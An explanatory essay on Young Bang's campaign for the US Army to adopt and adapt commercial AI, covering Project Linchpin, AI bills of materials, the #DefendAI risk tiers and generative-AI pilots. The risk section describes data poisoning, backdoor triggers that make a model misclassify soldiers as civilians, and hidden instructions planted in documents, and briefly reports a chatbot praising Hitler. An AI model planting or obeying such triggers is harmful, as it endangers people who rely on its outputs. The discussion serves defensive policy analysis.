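# Young Bang on Adopting Commercial AI in the US Army

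## Who Young Bang is and why he wanted the Army to adopt commercial AI

Young Bang was the second-ranking civilian in US Army acquisition from March 2022 to early 2025. He was principal deputy to the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, or ASA(ALT), whose office manages the Army's purchases of weapons, equipment and software. He had particular responsibility for software, data and artificial intelligence. In that job he argued, mostly to contractors and reporters, that industry builds better AI than the Army can, so the Army should use commercial models, retrain them on its own data where necessary, and put its effort into checking them.

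### Career and office

Bang's parents brought him to the United States from South Korea when he was five and supported the family by working low-wage jobs. He earned a degree in leadership and systems engineering at West Point and spent eight years as an officer in the Army and Army Reserve, according to Hagan (2022) in *The Army operates cutting-edge systems under new leadership*. He reached the rank of captain. He spent the rest of his career before 2022 in the private sector. He worked in telecommunications at MCI WorldCom and Ciena, briefly at KPMG Consulting, and for nearly 16 years at the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, where he rose to senior vice president. He was then chief growth officer at Atlas Research.

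At the Army, Bang reported to Douglas Bush, the assistant secretary. In *Congratulations to Our New PDASA*, Bush (2022) gave Bang a major role in finding better ways to buy software, use data and develop AI, and asked him to advise on everything else the office did. Bang's job was more to advise than to command. Bush, listed on a U.S. Army magazine's masthead as the Army Acquisition Executive, held the authority over Army programs that came with that title. Program offices ran the programs, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote the purchasing rules for all the services, and Congress approved the funding.

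Bang could start efforts by announcing plans, asking for prize competitions, having his staff draft standards and pressing the program offices. In West Point Association of Graduates' *Bang '93 Encourages Army to Pursue Sensor-Related Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2022), an Army official described him as "really pushing" the service to change on AI.

Bang went back to industry straight after leaving his Army post. In March 2025 he became chairman of the advisory board at Safe Pro, whose software searches drone imagery for landmines and unexploded shells. His job there was to get the software into US military systems, according to Safe Pro's *Fmr. Principal Deputy Asst. Secretary of the Army, Young J. Bang, Joins*. He was also an operating executive at the Carlyle Group, an investment firm. In December 2025 he joined Two Six Technologies, a national security contractor with about 900 staff,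 according to ExecutiveGov's *Former Deputy ASALT Young Bang Appointed President of Two Six Technologies*. He was promoted to president on April 14, 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *Two Six announces senior exec promotions*.

Bang worked in industry before and after he held office, and companies like his employers benefit when the Army buys more commercial technology. His argument may still be right, but his word alone is weak evidence that industry does the job better.

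### Three ways to get a model

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them, example by example, until the model's outputs are right often enough to be useful. An army can get a model in three ways, which differ mainly in who does the training.

The Army can train an AI model from scratch. It then chooses the training data, knows what that data contains and owns the model, but it also pays for everything, including specialists and computing. It may be able to afford this for a small model that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs, but a foundation model costs much more. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which answer questions and write text or code.

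The Army can adapt a model that someone else trained. One method, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller set of the Army's own examples, so that a detector trained on civilian street scenes learns to recognize tanks. Another method leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the model reference documents. To fine-tune a model on its own machines, the Army needs the parameters there, so it must either choose an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, or persuade a vendor to share its model's parameters.

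The Army can instead pay for access to a model that the vendor keeps, runs and updates. This is the quickest option, but it leaves the Army with the least control.

Where the model has to run often determines the choice. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, contrast two patterns in recent Pentagon buying. Office users increasingly get generative AI, which produces text, images or code, through large commercial licenses. A model on a satellite, or at a forward position with a poor connection, has to run on the equipment itself, and the program office is responsible for integration, testing and upgrades. Bang's argument relies on adaptation, the middle option. But his usual phrase, "third-party-generated algorithms", covered any model made outside the Army, and he seldom specified the terms on which the Army would hold it.

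### The argument

In outline, the case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Industry develops algorithms better than the Army does.
2. The Army has data that industry lacks, and some military tasks depend on it.
3. So the Army should adopt industry's models, retrain them on military data in an environment it controls, and remove the obstacles to doing so.

The arrangement is a reconstruction, but Bang stated each step in public during 2024. He put the first most bluntly in June, at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington, where he said the Army had tons of data but "we're not gonna develop our algorithms better than y'all" (Defense One, *Army to seek industry help on AI*, 2024). Breaking Defense (2024) reported that he repeated the point at DefenseTalks, another conference that month. "As I've been saying since I got here," he began, before saying that the Army would not do this better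 than industry and would adopt what industry had.

Bang had told reporters much the same that spring, so he wasn't saying it only to rooms full of vendors, whom he had reason to flatter because he wanted their help. In that briefing, which the trade outlet Breaking Defense reported, he also gave the second premise, that the Army might need to do extra training on "data sets that are very specific to the military's mission sets" and closed to commercial firms.

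ExecutiveGov's *Young Bang*, an account of his remarks from the same season, reports that the aim was to bring commercial vendors' algorithms straight into Army programs "so that we don't have to compete with them." He promised the Amazon audience that the Army would remove obstacles.

Bang's argument depends mostly on the first premise, which he supported from experience. He cited no test comparing an Army-built model with a commercial one in these reported remarks. He hardly needed one for foundation models, given what they cost to train. The claim is less obvious for a narrow model that processes data from one kind of sensor, because the data may be the scarce resource, and his second premise is that the Army has it.

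The move from the second step to the third also assumes, without stating it, that a model's lead will carry over to military data. Mark Kitz, who headed the program office for intelligence and sensors, said in May 2023 that the early prototypes had used very clean data, while the data from the Army's fielded systems would be "dirty". He expected to need many models that performed very differently from one data set to the next, according to AFCEA's *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence*. This could support Bang's case, since a buyer with a large market to choose from can try many models. It also means that the Army can't tell much from a commercial model's reputation about how it will do on a particular sensor without testing it there.

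Bang's earlier statements were less specific. In May 2022, two months into the job, he told Hagan, "I can help the Army build it and buy it," referring to cutting-edge technology in general. A year later he called the Army the biggest future consumer of AI among the services, which is consistent with his later position but doesn't state it. At the same event he warned that he would throw out any vendor who claimed to do everything. He wanted firms that did one piece extremely well.

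In 2024, Bang still did not rule out having the Army build its own AI. He said that spring that guarding against tampering is easier if you have developed the AI in a trusted environment that the Army or the Defense Department owns, "and we're going to do all that." He then turned to adopting vendors' algorithms. So he thought the Army should adopt commercial AI even though he saw a security advantage in building its own.

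He also mostly spoke of "algorithms" without saying which kind. The Army's plans at the time covered models for images, audio, language and tabular data, so some of his remarks may not have been about LLMs, which the Army was testing in separate pilots.

Bang has continued to speak about AI since leaving office. He gave a keynote at an industry AI summit on March 20, 2025, which Lyons-Burt (2025) previewed in *Young Bang Has Left DOD* as a chance to hear him talk candidly about AI. GovCIO Media's *Accelerating Army Innovation with AI, Acquisition Reform* (2025) lists the integration of commercial AI into defense systems among the topics of a later interview. His most quotable statements from this period are about his employers. For instance, he called Safe Pro's detector a "game-changer", but he chairs the company's advisory board, so such praise is expected and adds nothing to the general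 case for adopting commercial AI.

### Clearing the obstacles

In March 2024, Bang acted on this argument by announcing an AI implementation plan for ASA(ALT) with two stages, of 100 and 500 days. The first stage was a survey of obstacles to adoption. By the end of that stage, the Army was planning to adopt industry's products "without competing with commercial vendors" (Volkwine, 2024, *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline*). It had also produced a first draft of #DefendAI, a framework for handling the risks of outside models.

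The 500-day stage followed in the summer of 2024. In August, Bang and his deputy for software, Jennifer Swanson, added two projects to it, described in Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024). #BreakAI was about how to test a system when you don't know in advance how it will behave. #CounterAI was about protecting the Army's systems from attack and dealing with an adversary's AI. The 500 days would end in late 2025, so more than half of the plan was still ahead when Bang left.

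The biggest obstacle was how the Army handled its own data. "The Army has a huge amount of data," Bang said in the spring briefing. "We just have not mobilized or managed it well." If a general commercial model has to be adapted with Army data for military use, bad data ruins the plan, however good the model is.

The Army's answer was the Unified Data Reference Architecture (UDRA), a set of standards for how its programs store, describe and share data. Schere (2024), in *Army releases first version of Unified Data Reference Architecture*, quotes an Army description of the existing arrangement as "complex and focused on networks, systems and message protocols". A program that needed another program's data had to work with the system that held it. UDRA uses a "data mesh", in which each organization keeps its own database instead of moving everything into a single central store, or "data lake".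 Common rules make the databases compatible, so a model developer can draw on several of them without a custom connection to each.

Version 1.0 came out on March 22, 2024, after almost 18 months of revision. Swanson said that comments from industry had changed it nearly beyond recognition. The Army also opened a virtual laboratory where companies could check whether their tools worked with the new standards, as the U.S. Army's *Innovation Exchange Lab opens virtual doors to enable more rapid Army modernization* describes.

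The Army has published a data standard but is still some way from having clean data. It set up a data operations center as a six-month pilot in April 2026. In November it extended the pilot by a year while leaders decide what to do with it (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). The same week, Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many units are not built to do so. More than two years after UDRA, the second premise holds in the sense that the Army has the data, but it is much less certain that the Army can get that data to a model in usable form.

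### Project Linchpin

Project Linchpin was meant to bring commercial models and Army data together in a trusted environment for testing, retraining and delivering AI models. The program began in the program office for intelligence, electronic warfare and sensors, not with Bang. The office rolled it out in the fall of 2022, according to AFCEA.

Linchpin began with a practical problem. The office was buying a ground station called TITAN, which combines intelligence from many sensors and was required to use AI to reduce analysts' workload. Col. Chris Anderson, the project manager, had no way to acquire any AI. He also had terabytes of intelligence data in one place in the cloud for the first time. In Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*, he said his engineers proposed a pipeline, and the idea grew until it served the whole Army. Bang had wanted this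 expansion in 2023, when Linchpin's official scope was still sensors and intelligence.

In a slide deck, PEO IEW&S (2023), the program office, pictured Linchpin as a sports complex. Training and testing took place in an "AI Gymnasium", companies had a parking lot for easy access, and the data environment was the "Beverage Service". The program office supplied the facilities, set the rules and enforced them, but expected much of the talent to come from outside. A company would bring in a model, and the Army would test it against real Army data, retrain it if necessary, check it for tampering and pass it to the program that needed it.

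This came with four design principles, known as TORC: traceability, observability, replaceability and consumability. Replaceability matters most to Bang's argument because if the Army can replace one vendor's model with another's, it can rely on industry without depending on one company. Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's vice chief of staff, made the same point in 2023, calling models "disposable" and saying the Army hoped to "rip and replace" them.

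In September 2023 the Army awarded its first contracts for research on the TORC principles, together worth $2 million, to Booz Allen Hamilton and the software company Red Hat. The contracts ran for six months, with an option of up to five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record* (2023). Bang used to work at Booz Allen, but neither DefenseScoop nor Breaking Defense reported that he had any part in choosing it.

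By the following spring the Linchpin team had issued four formal requests for information and met more than 450 companies. The Army's small-business research program provided larger sums, putting nearly $10 million into five Linchpin-related companies in fiscal 2024. It forecast $45 million for fiscal 2025, about two-fifths of all its planned AI awards. These figures come from *ACCELERATING THE ARMY'S AI STRATEGY* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024), a promotional article by two Booz Allen employees on contract to the program.

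In slides from April 2024, CSIAC's *Project Linchpin* (2024), the Army called Linchpin its "first AI focused program of record", meaning a program with its own line in the multi-year budget. Linchpin did not yet have that status, and four months later officials expected it to get there, with full funding, in 2026. In October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, the new head of the program office, said the Army would probably rebrand Linchpin as "AI and ML tools" and fold it into its next-generation command network. He did not expect the Army to abandon the capability itself, according to Minadeo (2025), in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*.

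### The case for speed

Bang also favored adopting and retraining commercial AI because it is fast. "I can train algorithms literally overnight," he told a contractors' conference in October 2024, in a speech that Breaking Defense's *AI ASAP* covered, though he added that some took maybe a week. He contrasted this with the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's streamlined process for buying software, which requires a first usable release within a year. He wanted a sub-path for AI within it.

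Bang's comparison between a year and "overnight" is not quite fair as he stated it. Programs have up to a year from first committing funds to show that their software works, and must then deliver new capabilities at least annually. The rules in Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* encourage more frequent delivery and don't prevent a program from shipping a retrained model every week. "Overnight" also describes only the training run, not collecting and labeling the data beforehand or testing the model afterwards.

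The delay Bang was complaining about probably comes from plans, reviews and approvals. The Army could fix some of that by itself. Swanson said the same month that a new Army directive had cut software approval times from four months to a week or even a day (Flisi, 2024, *ACCELERATING ARMY DIGITAL TRANSFORMATION*).

Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, told the same conference that her office was "definitely not looking at a new pathway" and considered the existing one flexible enough. John Tenaglia, one of her aides, said programs could already mix purchasing methods. Neither ruled out a sub-path, and Bang praised the mixing. The Army's new infantry vehicle, the XM-30, used the software pathway for its code and a separate one for the vehicle, so that work on the code could move ahead of work on the hardware. Bang still wanted a faster process for AI.

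Bang had not secured a sub-path for AI within the software pathway by the time he left. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made that pathway the preferred route for all software development. That August, the official guidance in Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) listed sub-paths for applications, embedded systems and business systems, but none for AI.

Lugo and Davis have since supported the idea for different reasons. They took two hypothetical programs, an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator and a conventional flight planner, through the pathway's planning stage. At each point they asked whether a program office could tell from the written guidance what to do. It could for modular development and general cybersecurity. But the guidance was weak or missing on how to govern training data, trace a model's history and decide when a model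 has degraded enough to need retraining. The supplementary documents filled only some of these gaps, so Lugo and Davis recommend an AI sub-path.

The programs were hypothetical and the ratings were the two researchers' own judgments, so the study cannot show that these gaps have caused problems in real programs. Still, it makes a stronger case for Bang's proposal than his argument about speed did. An office that can retrain a model overnight still needs to know when to retrain it, on which data, and what to check before soldiers get the new version.

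## How much risk to accept from models the Army did not train

Bang conceded that AI is easier to secure when the Army develops it in its own environment, but he still wanted outside models. Nextgov's *The Army is trying to identify all the obstacles to adopting AI* (2024) reports that the threats he named included "poisoned datasets, adversarial attacks, Trojans". In effect, he was asking the Army to accept better models that it knew less about. His office tried to learn some of the missing information, first by asking vendors to document it and later by testing.

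### What can be wrong with someone else's model

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that it later behaves wrongly. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because a vendor that trains on the open web takes in whatever people have put there. Swanson said in 2024 that any commercial LLM learning from the internet "is poisoned today", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. That is true only in the loose sense that the web is full of false and hateful text, and she gave no example of deliberate sabotage. She was more worried about "regular" AI, the narrower models that soldiers would use to make decisions in battle.

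Deliberate poisoning seems to be easier than people had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack didn't require corrupting a fixed share of the data, so size did not protect the larger models in this experiment. But all the models were small by current standards, and an attacker would also have to get the documents past the vendor's filters. Gibberish is also a crude form of sabotage, and the study doesn't settle whether 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such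 as overlooking one kind of vehicle.

A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that stays dormant until a trigger appears. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A good trigger is rare in normal use, so the model passes ordinary tests. Bang and the reporters covering him also used "Trojan" for malicious code hidden in software. A code scanner may find that code, but it won't find behavior stored in a model's parameters. IARPA ran a research program on the problem, TrojAI, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) still recommended further security research.

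Adversarial attacks target a model after training. An attacker might paint a pattern on a truck that makes a detector miss it, or hide instructions in a document that an LLM will read. Owning the training environment helps less against these attacks, since a model the Army trained itself can be fooled in the same ways. The main advantage of an Army-trained model would be that an enemy can't buy or download a copy to practice on.

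Defense One included poor version control among the risks Bang wanted vendors to address. It is more mundane and probably more common. An update can change how a model behaves, so a test result applies only to the version the Army tested. Unless someone records which version is running where, the Army can't tell whether a fielded model is the one it approved.

### The AI bill of materials

Bang first suggested an AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, at an Army conference in Philadelphia in May 2023. He took the idea from the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the buyer can look up which programs contain it. In C4ISRNET's *US Army may ask defense industry to disclose AI algorithms*, Bang said the Army was "toying with the notion" to manage cyber risks, and "not to get at vendor IP" (intellectual property).

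By August Bang was calling AI-BOMs "critical for us". He wanted outside algorithms to help the Army catch up with China (Breaking Defense, *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to ‘catch up’ to China*, 2023), but each might introduce new vulnerabilities. He told the audience that, depending on what the Army asked for, companies might object, "That's basically RIP." *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (Demarest, 2023) and the Breaking Defense article both quote the remark this way, though "our IP" sounds almost identical and makes more sense. Bang promised that the Army would not reverse engineer anyone's product.

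Vendors still had reason to worry. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials* that a customer holding a company's algorithms might copy them or let a competitor see them. The Army was also asking for much more than a list of components. The security firm Trail of Bits, which answered the Army's formal request for ideas, described three parts of the AI bill of materials in *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024): an ordinary software bill of materials, a description of the model (its architecture, training data, training settings and intended use), and a history of where the data came from.

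In April 2024 Bang dropped the plan. The Army would instead ask for a summary card, which he described as "more like a baseball card that's got certain stats about the algorithm". Breaking Defense quoted him as saying the card would be less threatening to industry. He also turned to building up the Army's own testing.

The AI-BOM would not have offered much protection against poisoned data, because a vendor can't declare poisoning it doesn't know about. Trail of Bits supported the idea of an AI-BOM but warned that attacks on web-scale training data might be impossible to detect, and that practical tools for tracing data's origins were "still years away".

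The bigger loss was the ability to look up which models used a given dataset. Suppose researchers discover next year that someone tampered with a popular public dataset. With AI-BOMs on file, an official could take an afternoon to find every fielded model whose vendor had declared using it. With baseball cards, the official would probably have to call the vendors. Testing is a poor substitute because the tester doesn't know what trigger to look for. But a test does measure a model's behavior, whereas an AI-BOM includes only what the vendor knows and is willing to disclose. The Army also kept the goodwill of companies whose models it wanted. It might have kept most of that goodwill and most of the ability to trace datasets by requiring AI-BOMs only for models going into weapons.

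The Army did go ahead with bills of materials for ordinary software. U.S. Army's *ASA(ALT) DES*, a page from the office Swanson used to run, describes a policy requiring them in nearly all new software purchases by February 2025. The policy covers the code around a model but not the data used to train it.

Others have since revived the AI-BOM. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy lieutenant for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, recommends a standard version with seven parts:

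1. a description of the model and its performance
2. a description of its training and test data
3. a record of how the developer trained it
4. a list of any pre-trained models inside it
5. a list of its software dependencies
6. the results of security tests in which people attacked it
7. the rights the government holds in each component

The sixth part would put the test results in the same file as the disclosures, so an official wouldn't have to choose between them. The proposal is Courtney's, not Navy policy. His account of the Army also needs some care. He describes Army Futures Command as managing Project Linchpin, but the project belonged to an acquisition program office.

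The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, does not require an AI-BOM. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says the act orders the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI that covers data poisoning, set security requirements for buying AI, and form a team to develop a common assessment framework. On bills of materials, Courtney quotes only the explanatory statement that accompanied the act, which says software policies should apply to AI "where feasible".

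The act also bans AI from China (including DeepSeek), Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allows case-by-case waivers. A list of components would make the ban easier to enforce, because a vendor can build a product on a foreign open-weight model and sell it under an American name.

In June 2026 Bynum, a House member from Oregon, tried to go further with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would bar the Pentagon from any contract involving AI unless the contractor supplied a bill of materials and could update it within 48 hours of a request. The amendment was offered to the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill and was not law. Intellectual property is still the main point of dispute. In October, while the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense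 Authorization Act* (2026) to provisions in both that would presume broad government rights in whatever contractors deliver.

### #DefendAI and its tiers

After dropping the AI-BOM, Bang's office relied mainly on #DefendAI, a framework that he and Swanson presented on May 22, 2024. (Officials said that ChatGPT had suggested the name.) The idea is to match the protection to the damage a failure could do. Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* describes three tiers:

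- **High risk:** weapons and tactical systems, where an error or a hidden flaw could kill someone. Each one needs protections tailored to its particular use.
- **Medium risk:** business systems, such as accounting and personnel, and systems that face the public, such as websites. Similar systems can share a set of reusable protections.
- **Low risk:** systems cut off from wider networks, or open only to people inside the Defense Department. These may need only the "light touch" protections built into Project Linchpin.

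On July 31 the Army sent industry a first version for comment. Bang said it covered about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 types of control. The Army drew the tiers as an upside-down pyramid with high risk at the top. Federal News Network quotes Bang as saying there would be more controls "the lower you go", which seems to conflict with weapons getting the strictest controls. In December, Swanson (2024) clarified in *The Calculus of Caution* that every system would get the basic controls, called Layer 1, and more critical systems would get further layers.

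Swanson also sorted systems by their value and the harm a compromise could do, and no longer by whether they were isolated. This was an improvement, because a targeting computer in a bunker with no outside connection is both tactical and isolated. Under the May version, someone could have argued for putting it in either the top tier or the bottom one.

Suppose the Army uses the same LLM for two jobs. In the first, clerks use it on an internal network to search regulations. One clerk asks how much leave a soldier can carry over, and the LLM cites the wrong paragraph. The clerk opens the regulation, sees the mistake and has lost only a few minutes, so standard protections are enough for this job.

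In the second job, the LLM advises on fires, meaning artillery and missile strikes. Staff give it sensor reports and ask which target to hit first. A mistake could kill civilians or the Army's own soldiers. The protections would have to include tests on data from the theater where the unit will fight. As Linchpin's head, Bharat Patel, said of Europe and the Pacific, "the trees are different". Testers would also plant false reports to try to fool the LLM. The vendor could not update it without permission, and a person would have to approve each strike.

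The parameters are identical in both jobs, so if the model contains a Trojan, both systems have it. Approving "the model" therefore means little, and the Army has to approve each use. Uses also change, since an officer who has forty targets to rank and the regulations tool already open may paste the targets into it. #DefendAI sorted systems, and it isn't clear how it would have handled a change in how one was used.

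### Deciding with incomplete knowledge

When the framework launched, Bang acknowledged that AI would still carry risk: "We recognize that there is going to be risk associated with everything." That summer he told a ground vehicle conference that he wanted officials to be able to make "risk-based decisions with some controls", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans for faster AI adoption, for defense too* (2024). In practice, an official would look at the evidence on a model and decide whether it could go into a weapon or only into a business system.

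This is a sensible way to think about risk, and armies already treat other dangerous equipment this way. But the person deciding needs a decent estimate of the risk. The Army can estimate how often a shell will fail because it has fired a great many, but it has no comparable record for a new LLM.

Swanson intended her version of the framework as a toolkit for program managers to assess their own systems, but a manager with a deadline has a reason to choose a lower layer. She also defined risk as the chance of failing to achieve an Army objective, and wrote that potential harm or injury has "to be tolerated at some level". By that definition, an AI system that endangers bystanders counts as risky only if protecting them is one of the objectives.

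Bang hoped that #BreakAI, his testing initiative, would provide better evidence. Swanson said the aim was to be "totally confident" that models would give soldiers the right answer. That is a much stricter standard than Bang's, and no test can meet it. Bang said in October 2024 that software is deterministic while algorithms are probabilistic, and that "as we get to AGI, we don't know how to test for them", according to MeriTalk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-like abilities in all areas.

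Conventional software gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can work through a list of cases and expect the results to hold. An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so testing has to estimate how often it fails. If it passes 300 independent trials without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). Showing a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. These results hold only for inputs like the ones tested, and an enemy will look for inputs the test didn't cover.

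These concerns don't depend on AGI. Swanson was already asking that spring how to test AI that isn't deterministic. She also said that the Army had asked perhaps a hundred companies how to develop, secure and update machine learning in one continuous loop, and that their answer was "umm". This is awkward for Bang's position, because he was counting on industry to supply both the models and the tools to secure and test them. Researchers at Picatinny Arsenal, where the Army develops weapons, have also asked companies for a reliable way to certify AI, which lacks the traceability of ordinary software, according to *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

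The Army planned to keep some of its #CounterAI work secret because Swanson did not want to show adversaries how it would counter them.

### Whether there is time to test

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, argues that the Pentagon isn't allowing enough time to test commercial models. Commenting in 2025 on the Pentagon's contracts with four companies for such models, she said that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the contracts' schedules. In the same remarks, published by the institute, she noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office, and said that commercial models pose a much greater security threat than models built for military use.

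Khlaaf's objection also applies to #DefendAI, although she was not talking about it and Bang had left by then. She and Bang both thought that a model built under military control is easier to secure. Bang thought commercial models were good enough to justify the extra checking, but Khlaaf doubted that anyone was doing it.

She also gave the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which praised Hitler after the company changed its standing instructions. The Army could not have predicted this by testing Grok the day before the change. This is the version-control problem again, and it is worst when the vendor runs the model and can change it at will.

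The Army tried to solve the time problem with tiers and automation. "The intent is to automate all this," Bang said of #DefendAI. The tiers let testers spend less time on a tool for looking up leave rules and more on one that picks targets, but they don't shorten the work on the targeting tool. Automation can run thousands of tests overnight, but only after someone has worked out what to test and what counts as passing. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Pentagon had no standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. So the Army's approach is fairly good for office software but weak for weapons, where Khlaaf's objection matters most.

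Pressure to move quickly has grown since then. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the latest models be ready for use within 30 days of public release. Courtney says that approval to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months in all three services he studied, though Swanson had claimed much faster approvals for the Army in 2024. Hegseth also wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Bang wanted officials to weigh the risk of each use, and a general rule that speed comes first leaves them less room to do so. Congress has pushed slightly the other way in the fiscal 2026 act, which bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain teams that test its systems by attacking them unless it first gives Congress a certification.

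### The framework after Bang

The two officials who had promoted #DefendAI soon left, Bang in early 2025 and Swanson by April, when GovConWire (2025) reported that she was joining a company's board. The Army's page for her old office now lists four areas of work: digital engineering, modular open systems, modernization protection and system-of-systems architecture. It doesn't mention #DefendAI. The Army may have renamed #DefendAI or moved it elsewhere rather than ended it, but there is no sign of a finished framework that program managers have to follow.

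The name is no longer used, but the tiers have either survived or been reinvented. Courtney proposes a joint certification system in which a chatbot for office work would get an automated check within 72 hours, an intelligence or logistics aid would get a 15-day review, and a weapon would go through the full process.

The Army has also kept Bang's preference for fast, continuous checks over a long inspection at the end. Security teams scan the software for its new command network as developers add it and throughout its use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division is testing the network, said that taking it all apart for security scans afterwards "would take forever". These scans are good at finding known flaws in code, but they could all miss a Trojan in a model's parameters.

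## Generative AI and the decisions left to people

In 2024 Bang's office applied the argument for adopting commercial AI to its own work by setting out to test commercial LLMs on the paperwork for buying equipment, where a person can check a draft before anyone acts on it. Jennifer Swanson, the deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, announced the tests and explained them publicly.

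### Two pilots for office work

In June 2024 Swanson said the office hoped to start an LLM pilot in July, as part of the 500-day plan. She expected the largest gains in contracts and policy, Breaking Defense reported, though she did not think the LLM would write contracts straight away. It would run in a cloud environment rated Impact Level 5, which can hold controlled unclassified information. The Army has to protect this material, such as a company's bid, even though it isn't secret. Staff can't paste it into a public chatbot, so a contracting office would get little use from an LLM without that rating.

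Swanson said that the Army's own data would train the LLM, but she may not have meant training in the strict sense. She also said the LLM would cite its sources, which suggests that it would look up answers in a set of Army documents. That approach is cheaper than training and easier to correct, because an office can replace an outdated regulation in minutes instead of retraining the model.

ASA(ALT) also had a new generative AI policy that required a human in the loop, meaning a person had to approve the output before it took effect. "We don't know what we're getting right now," Swanson explained.

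#CalibrateAI followed in October. It looks like the July pilot under a new name and three months late, since it came from the same office and had the same security rating and the same promise of citations. But the announcement, U.S. Army's *Army launches pilot to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (2024), did not connect the two. Swanson now spoke of "off-the-shelf AI tools" that would query "curated document sets", and no longer of training. The Army also relied on a security approval from elsewhere in the Defense Department, which saved it from starting its own.

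The consulting firm LMI supplied the tool, LIGER, at no cost to the Army, according to AFCEA's *Army Launches Generative AI Pilot for Acquisition*. An Army spokesperson told Luckenbaugh (2025), in *Army, Pentagon Explore AI's Potential to Transform Acquisition*, that LIGER's tasks would include summarizing companies' replies to the Army's requests for information. LIGER would cite its sources and warn users when an answer might be a hallucination, a false statement that an LLM presents as fact.

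A month later, #CalibrateAI joined Project Athena, a wider trial of commercial generative AI led by the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, and the Office of Enterprise Management. Swanson (2024) wrote in *#CalibrateAI/Project Athena Update* that the Army was collecting prompts and reference documents from across the service so that each tool being evaluated could base its answers on Army facts and language.

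The Army doesn't seem to have published separate results for #CalibrateAI, but officials described what they had learned from its tests more generally. According to ExecutiveBiz's *GenAI at the Army* (2025), LLMs helped staff break down vendors' proposals and helped lawyers organize long regulations, but gave muddled answers when the Army tried them with its helicopter fleet's safety software. Garciga concluded that the Army needed to understand its data sets before applying an LLM to them.

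The other lesson was about cost. In Federal News Network's *Army readies new AI guidance based on lessons learned*, Garciga described a command that used cloud AI tools to analyze a national-level data problem within 48 hours. The analysis needed processors that nobody had budgeted for, and the bill put a program at financial risk. The Army could not have learned much about such costs from a tool that LMI supplied free.

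None of these accounts gives an error rate or the number of hours saved. The closest figure is for a different tool, AcqBot, which drafts contract language for the Pentagon. Radha Plumb, who headed the Pentagon's AI office, told Luckenbaugh that AcqBot had increased the speed of contract writing by about 400 percent, but that figure does not measure the quality of the contracts.

Even so, the results fit Bang's view that the Army must sometimes adapt the commercial AI it adopts. The LLMs did well on documents much like those of any large company, and badly in the one reported test that involved military equipment. Bang had said that commercial models might need extra training for such data, and there is no sign that anyone retrained these. The failure counts against buying a general LLM and expecting it to know about helicopters without further training. However, the models dated from 2024,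 and current ones might do better. The Army was satisfied enough to continue. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army's LLM workspace, introduced in May 2025, grew out of Athena.

### What Bang said about LLMs and about combat

Bang hardly mentioned LLMs by name in his reported remarks from 2024. One apparent exception is from the June Amazon summit, where GovCIO Media's *CIA, Army Tech Leaders Cite Speed, Safety in AI Priorities* quotes him as wanting to adopt "third-party generative algorithms". Nextgov/FCW's *Army plans multiple AI industry partnerships* (2024) covers the same speech but quotes the phrase as "third party-generated algorithms". Nextgov/FCW is probably right, because that was his usual phrase and it fits better with his wish to adopt them "as fast as y'all are building". If so, he was talking about outside AI in general rather than generative AI.

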